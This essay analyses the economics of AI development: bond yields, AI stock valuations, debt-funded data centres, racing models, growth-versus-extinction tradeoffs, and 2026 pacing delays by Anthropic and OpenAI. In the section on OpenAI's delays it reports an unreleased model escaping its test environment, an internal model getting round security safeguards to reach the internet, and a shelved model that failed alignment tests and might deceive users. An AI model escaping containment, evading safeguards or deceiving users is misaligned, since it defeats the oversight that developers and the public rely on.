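Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth makes government debt safer. When growth slows, the US government's mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of tax revenue it loses. Conversely, faster growth greatly improves the public finances. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of a debt now worth $32 trillion, and would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed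 for it, though the post also gives a figure of 1.01 points for the same case. Using the lower figure, a 0.09-point fall in yields after a release would require investors to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points.

This calculation depends heavily on the distant future, since the government is on course to run large deficits for the next 30 years. Congress might also use the windfall for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. The calculation uses today's tax system, which would collect less from wages if AI replaced many workers.

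The market data give the explanation little support. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default. The gap between company and government debt yields also didn't widen around good-news releases, as it should have if government debt had become safer relative to company debt.

The effect might instead depend on who gains from AI. In another of Maresca's models, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, AI enriches shareholders, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer. The second group then saves more, which lowers interest rates even though the economy grows faster. Rates could also fall if the gains went to wealthy people who saved most of them.

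*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) complicates all these explanations. The study added releases of open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed-model releases and rose by roughly 0.1 points around open-weight ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may expect the gains from open-weight models to spread more widely, which would fit an explanation based on who benefits. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved AI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, the distinction that mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

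The samples are too small to settle this. More than half of Andrews and Farboodi's dates fall in 2025, when releases came so close together that the periods around them overlap. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved in a clear direction around the releases, which is odd if the releases contained important news about AI. The study also ends before the faster progress of 2026. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026), the 30-year government bond yield was close to its highest in 20 years by that August, so other forces outweighed whatever effect the releases had on yields.

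### AI shares as insurance

Faster growth can lower share prices. Suppose a company's dividends grow at the same rate as consumption and nothing is uncertain. Its share price is then the yearly dividend divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate, and r − g equals ρ + (γ − 1)g. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, the share costs 100 times its dividend whatever the growth rate. If γ is 2, raising growth from 2 to 20 percent cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to about 5 times. The company will pay much larger dividends, but the higher interest rate makes them worth less today. Chow and colleagues therefore consider interest rates a better guide than share prices to when investors expect transformative AI.

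AI companies are a special case because their dividends could grow much faster than the economy. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, explains why even people who fear AI might buy AI stocks. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by half but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15 to 32 percent. Their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth.

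AI shares then pay out when investors most need the money, so investors will pay extra for them as protection. At the model's assumed level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much after the leap as before it.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Price of AI shares per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares per dollar of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
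| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, investors pay twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends, even though they hope it never happens. If one leap in five caused human extinction, the price of AI shares would fall to $20.50, because the shares can't insure investors against a leap that kills them.

The effect depends on investors being unable to buy shares in the private companies and future start-ups that would gain most, so it should shrink as more AI companies go public.

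Ordinary optimism about profits could explain high prices equally well. The two explanations should lead to different returns, since people who buy shares as insurance accept a lower average return, just as homeowners pay more in fire-insurance premiums than they expect to claim. But a few years of AI share prices aren't enough to estimate that average, especially if the event that would trigger the payout has never happened.

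AI agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paper's main text, proofs and code from Chen's page-and-a-half outline, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand. Chen warns in a preface that one result is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction is impossible. That result is about when investors would want to block AI development even though its benefits outweighed its costs. The share prices above don't depend on it.

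### What a boom can leave behind

Even if AI shares are overpriced, the boom may leave the economy permanently richer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which high share prices encourage companies to invest in AI. AI takes over some of people's work, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger fraction of their income than workers do. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping.

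Such an economy can settle in a state with little AI or one with a great deal, with a threshold between them. Investors with realistic expectations never push the economy across this threshold, because the low interest rates that would justify so much investment appear only after the capital exists. Investors who overestimate the returns may push it across.

Investors have to build enough capital to sustain the boom before disappointing returns lower their expectations too far. If they at first expect an extra return of x, and actual returns keep disappointing them, their expectation falls to x/(1 + ht) after t years, where h is their initial speed of learning. Suppose, for illustration, that they start by expecting an extra 4 percentage points a year. To keep going, the boom needs them to expect at least 2 points at first, and this requirement falls steadily to zero over the five years it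 takes to build enough capital.

With h at 0.5, investors expect 2.7 points after one year and 2 points after two years. The boom requires only 1.6 and 1.2 points at those dates, so it lasts long enough. With h at 2, investors expect only 1.3 points after one year, which is too low, so investment collapses and the economy returns to its old state.

The capital must also be worth replacing when it wears out. In Caballero's model, a unit of AI capital has to save more in wages each year than it costs in depreciation. If chips worth $1 million lose a quarter of their value in a year, they must save more than $250,000 in wages that year. Earlier booms left railways and fibre-optic cables that people could use for decades. Data-centre buildings and power lines may last that long too, but most of today's chips won't.

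If the boom succeeds, workers earn higher wages but a smaller share of total income. The investors who paid for it bear the losses when share prices fall. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so they don't show whether the 2026 boom is large enough to cross any threshold. In the model, investors fund the boom by consuming less, whereas technology companies in 2026 borrowed much of the money.

### Borrowing for the build-out

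Anthropic could fund part of its spending by selling stock instead of borrowing. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The $81 billion raised would cover about two years of compute and infrastructure spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. To give them a return of 10 percent a year, it must eventually earn about $175 billion a year in profit, assuming profits stop growing after that. That is more than two and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could reach this through fast growth in ordinary sales, without an intelligence explosion, so the price alone doesn't show that investors expect one.

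The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have turned to the bond market. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest of them will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The five largest sold an average of about $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. Cloud companies and data-centre developers together accounted for about a third of the growth in global bond sales in the first ten months of 2026, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026).

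Wider definitions give much larger totals. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. The companies would have to pay some of these commitments only if a partner failed, so the figure measures what they might owe in a crisis and is far more than they have borrowed.

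Debt makes a fall in value more dangerous. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of borrowed money, and the data centre then loses 30 percent of its value. The owners lose their entire $2 billion, and the lenders can recover only $7 billion. If the owners had put up all the money, they would have lost $3 billion, but nobody would have defaulted.

Losses can also spread through circular deals. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on chips from the same company. The chip maker reports $10 billion of extra sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Its lenders may then discover that the investment and the sales they were relying on both depended on the developer.

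The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned about these arrangements in November. *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, reports that the Bank described AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes stress in one area more likely to reach another. The Bank also said that share prices still looked high on some measures, despite a recent fall, and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expect from AI.

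People who lend to AI companies at fixed rates could lose money if AI disappoints, but they could also lose money if an intelligence explosion raises real interest rates. If real rates rose by two percentage points, a bond with a single fixed payment due in ten years would lose about 18 percent of its value, and one due in 30 years would lose about 45 percent.

So much borrowing can raise interest rates long before any explosion. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) explains that data-centre investment is pushing American rates up, but that weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. In a speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks, a central banker makes a similar point about the present, but adds that rates could fall later, once AI has made the economy more productive or if it gives the well-off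 a larger share of income. In Caballero's model, rates are also higher during the boom and lower afterwards.

Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes the argument of Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, that if people widely expect AI to make them richer, they may spend some of the gains before receiving them. That could cause inflation, and the Federal Reserve might have to raise rates.

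### Running out of GDP

Spending on AI can't keep growing much faster than the economy. Suppose the world invests $1 trillion in AI this year, a round number for illustration, and doubles the amount every year. In five years it would be investing $32 trillion a year. That is more than a quarter of today's roughly $120 trillion world economy, and about as much as the world now invests in everything, from houses to power stations.

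Faster economic growth wouldn't postpone this limit for long. If the world economy grew by 10 percent a year, it would be about 60 percent larger after five years. AI spending that doubled every year would reach the same share of the economy only about ten months later.

If AI spending then grew only as fast as an ordinary economy, at 3 percent a year, developers could still buy more compute each year because chips keep improving. At the present pace of improvement, the compute they could buy would grow about 1.4-fold a year, down from about 3.3-fold recently. The continuous growth rate would fall by about 70 percent.

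This would slow AI research most if the strength of the feedback loop, f, was below 1. In that case, if the growth of both people and chips fell by 70 percent, the long-run pace of algorithmic progress would also fall by 70 percent. If f had already passed 1, progress could keep accelerating with the chips developers already had.

Whether an explosion begins may therefore depend on whether f reaches 1 before investment hits its limit. Suppose f is 0.6 today. If it rises by 0.1 a year as AI takes over more research, it reaches 1 in four years, about a year before investment hits the limit in this example. If it rises by 0.05 a year, it takes eight years, and the slowdown in investment comes first. Nobody has measured how fast f is rising, and a slower supply of chips might slow the rise.

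Lenders would probably lose patience long before AI investment reached a quarter of world output. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution. This is a lender's view, since Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, but bond buyers had already become more selective by August 2026. 金融界 reported that they were withdrawing a much larger share of their initial orders, though companies still found buyers.

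If lenders stopped lending, developers would keep the chips they owned and might be able to rent others for less from struggling data-centre companies. They would still have to pay staff, electricity bills and suppliers whose contracts they couldn't cancel. A credit squeeze a year before AI research became self-sustaining could delay an explosion by several years, but the same squeeze a year later might hardly slow it.

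## Incentives to race and to slow down

A shortage of credit would slow every developer, but a developer with plenty of money could also choose to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

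If only one developer slows down, it alone loses customers and becomes less likely to win the race, while everyone shares the benefit of the reduced danger. A developer may therefore go faster than it thinks wise.

A company may also race because it distrusts its rivals. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) imagines a company that expects an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it wins, and 60 percent if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. But racing can make everyone less careful. If this company and its rival are equally likely to win, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If the company speeds up and raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, but the rush lowers the chance of a good outcome under either winner by three percentage points, the overall chance falls to 69 percent.

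### The racing model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

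In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

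s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives a number above 1. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an e of 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

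| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 10 and e is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because a weak team that has taken risks is then less likely to win.

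Knowledge increases the danger in this model because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Today's developers can test one another's products and watch the same leaderboards, so the last column probably describes them best. However, nobody has measured µ, which depends on how much time a developer saves by skimping. The model also assumes one race with one winner, and teams that judge the danger correctly. A team that underestimated the danger would take more risks than the table implies.

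### Growth against extinction

Faster growth might be worth some danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much a planner who cares about everyone should accept. In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of human extinction. The planner keeps using AI as long as

g ≥ δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Growth of 10 percent therefore justifies a 1 percent risk, which costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, but not a 2 percent risk, which costs 12 percent.

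As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them, and the planner stops using AI when v reaches 10. The timing depends on γ, which has the same meaning as in the interest-rate formula. With γ at 1, the planner uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction for a 57 percent rise in consumption.

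In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the moment people adopt the technology. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

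When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone, so even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they directly offset the chance of dying.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen them, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

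Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk than the table shows.

Jones also notes that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk, but does not calculate how long to wait. The second model's formulas do give the reduction in risk that would justify a one-year delay. Suppose γ is 2 and adopting AI now carries a 3 percent chance of extinction. If AI brings only faster growth, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to about 2.86 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait has to lower the risk to about 2.4 percent. A small reduction in risk can therefore justify a year of lost growth, but the reduction must be larger when waiting also means lost years of life.

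### When speeding up pays only the firm

Jones's planner counts everyone's losses, whereas a firm counts mainly its own. The firm gains by speeding up if

p × V > b × q × H

Here p is the added chance of winning, V is the prize, q is the added chance of an accident, H is the total harm the accident would do, and b is the share of that harm the firm would bear.

In a hypothetical example, two evenly matched firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion. One of them can raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points by cutting back its testing, an expected gain of $100 billion. This also adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $250 billion. The firm itself would bear only $400 billion of the damage, or 8 percent, so its own expected loss is $20 billion. Because this is less than its expected gain, the firm speeds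 up.

Most of the firm's gain comes from its rival, so it is not a gain for society. Even if customers benefit by $60 billion from getting the technology sooner, society has a net loss of $190 billion.

If the rival also speeds up, the firms again have even chances, but the risk of an accident has risen by ten percentage points. If an accident would cost each firm $400 billion, each is now $40 billion worse off on average than if neither had sped up. Yet a firm that slowed down alone would lose $100 billion to save $20 billion in expected accident costs.

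| Change to the example | Firm's gain from speeding up | Firm's expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $20 billion | Speed up |
| Liable, but worth only $1.5 trillion | $100 billion | $75 billion | Speed up |
| Liable and insured for all the damage | $100 billion | $250 billion | Hold back |
| Far ahead, so speed adds only 1 point | $10 billion | $20 billion | Hold back |
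| Winner gets $550 billion, loser $450 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | Hold back |

Liability alone does not change the decision, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. It would have to bear at least $2 trillion of the damage for the expected loss to match the gain. A firm with full insurance would hold back if its insurer raised the premium to match the added risk.

A large lead also makes the firm more careful, although real leads may be too short to have this effect. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

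### Anthropic's delays

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published that essay on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two further "costly delays." Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse filters, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

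The delay in pretraining probably sets Anthropic back, but by less than six weeks of progress, because it can keep refining the models it has already pretrained. On the OpenRouter estimates discussed earlier, a leading developer that stopped all improvement to its products for six weeks would lose about a fifth of its market share. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway.

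Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading doesn't prove that the delay did no financial harm, because investors may also have welcomed better security. Some startup customers were worried, as Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

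Moving staff is a clearer sacrifice, because it takes labour away from capabilities research whether or not the training schedule changes. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and better algorithms found in that time can go into the model when training starts.

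The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it throughout an intelligence explosion. Amodei also proposed a longer wait required by law, initially 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates of the effects of both waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
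|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these waits comes close to that.

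A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development only slightly until progress becomes very fast. If a new generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent to the cycle. If a generation takes four weeks, the same wait adds 50 percent. The wait works like the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis, although a developer can avoid part of the delay by using older models.

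The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop instead of slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### OpenAI's delays and the response of rivals

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a training delay in September after an internal model got round security safeguards to reach the internet, which may be part of the same episode.

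OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision may have cost it about a month of sales of a newer model. But a model that deceives its users might also have driven customers away, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back.

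These delays are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than Anthropic's, because OpenAI was responding to visible failures. But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, and thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American developers.

Rivals have copied some measures. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On the day Amodei announced the training delay, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Lotz's account of the essay does not mention a matching delay.

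Amodei calls the strategy behind these moves a "Race to the Top." Many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Reputation can change companies' incentives, but so far it seems to work best for measures that slow development only a little.

### The statement against Anthropic

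In the week Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, the kind of promise that, under the racing model, companies find hard to keep.

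Amodei replies that a careful company at the frontier can raise everyone's standards. He says this "Race to the Top" doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. But he concedes that leading the field also speeds up AI development.

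Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic draws its competitors into both the race towards superintelligence and the race towards better safety. If the best safety practices are still inadequate, speeding up rivals to make them safer is a bad trade-off. The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals and how much safer it makes them, and nobody has measured either.

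The statement did not stop Anthropic from going public. The company could still lose recruits over it, since a reputation for safety matters most to them. If that happens, Anthropic would have a stronger reason to slow down, but a rival without that reputation would feel little pressure to do so.

### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying new safety laws should not protect them from liability. Both think liability is necessary but not enough.

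The main objection to liability is that no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. In the example above, compulsory insurance solved this problem, but insurers might refuse to cover trillions of dollars of damage. Liability would work better for smaller accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers.

Strict liability could also lead a developer to withhold a model that would do more good than harm, because the developer would pay for all the harm while customers kept much of the benefit. A rule that requires only reasonable care reduces this problem, but courts may struggle to decide what care is reasonable when the technology changes every few months.

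### Limits on the pace of progress

A government could limit the speed of AI development directly by requiring developers to wait, capping the compute used for capabilities research, or blocking training until safeguards catch up. Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking training than about compute caps, because a developer could then resume sooner by making its models safer. A new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is needed. Lifland prefers compute caps and warns that decisions to block training would rest on contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature.

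Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research, so it would lose less revenue than if it had to switch off its chips.

A limit on all American developers would remove their fear of falling behind one another, but not their fear of foreign competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a one-year delay could erase it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and fewer advances to steal. This argument is good while Chinese companies are behind and copying, but it would become much weaker once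 they caught up, because they could then advance through their own research.

Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause immediately to show China that it is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

Delay also means that people wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. If advanced AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1 percent, a year's delay would lead to about 40 million additional deaths in a world of eight billion people. The delay would save the same number of people, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. A long delay is therefore hard to justify unless developers or governments use the time to make AI safer.

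### Reporting on automated research

Limits are hard to enforce if nobody outside a company knows how fast its research is moving. Dean and Larsen propose audited compute disclosures, which would help. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to give outside evaluators permanent access.

Reporting could make a race worse, however. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the most risks when they can see that a rival is close behind. Published figures would also help foreign competitors judge how far behind they were. Companies could avoid much of this by giving detailed figures to a regulator and publishing only summaries, though investors and independent researchers would then learn less.

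### Agreements between developers

In the two-firm example, both firms would gain if each could be sure that the other would hold back. One option is Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit based on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures, because a developer could manipulate the loss. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

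An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Competition law is meant to stop companies from jointly restricting what they sell, and in the simulated release race described earlier, a cartel released new models less often than customers wanted. Constantin reports that Amodei wants an exemption from American antitrust law so that developers can coordinate, and that Europe has no equivalent authority to ask for one. A narrow exemption could cover agreements on safety limits but not on prices or customers. However, a closer alliance among the leading developers might weaken competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues helps prevent a concentration of power.

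A voluntary agreement would also not bind any company or country that refused to join. If one of these outsiders were close behind, the members would have a reason to break the agreement, the same one that once led them to race one another.
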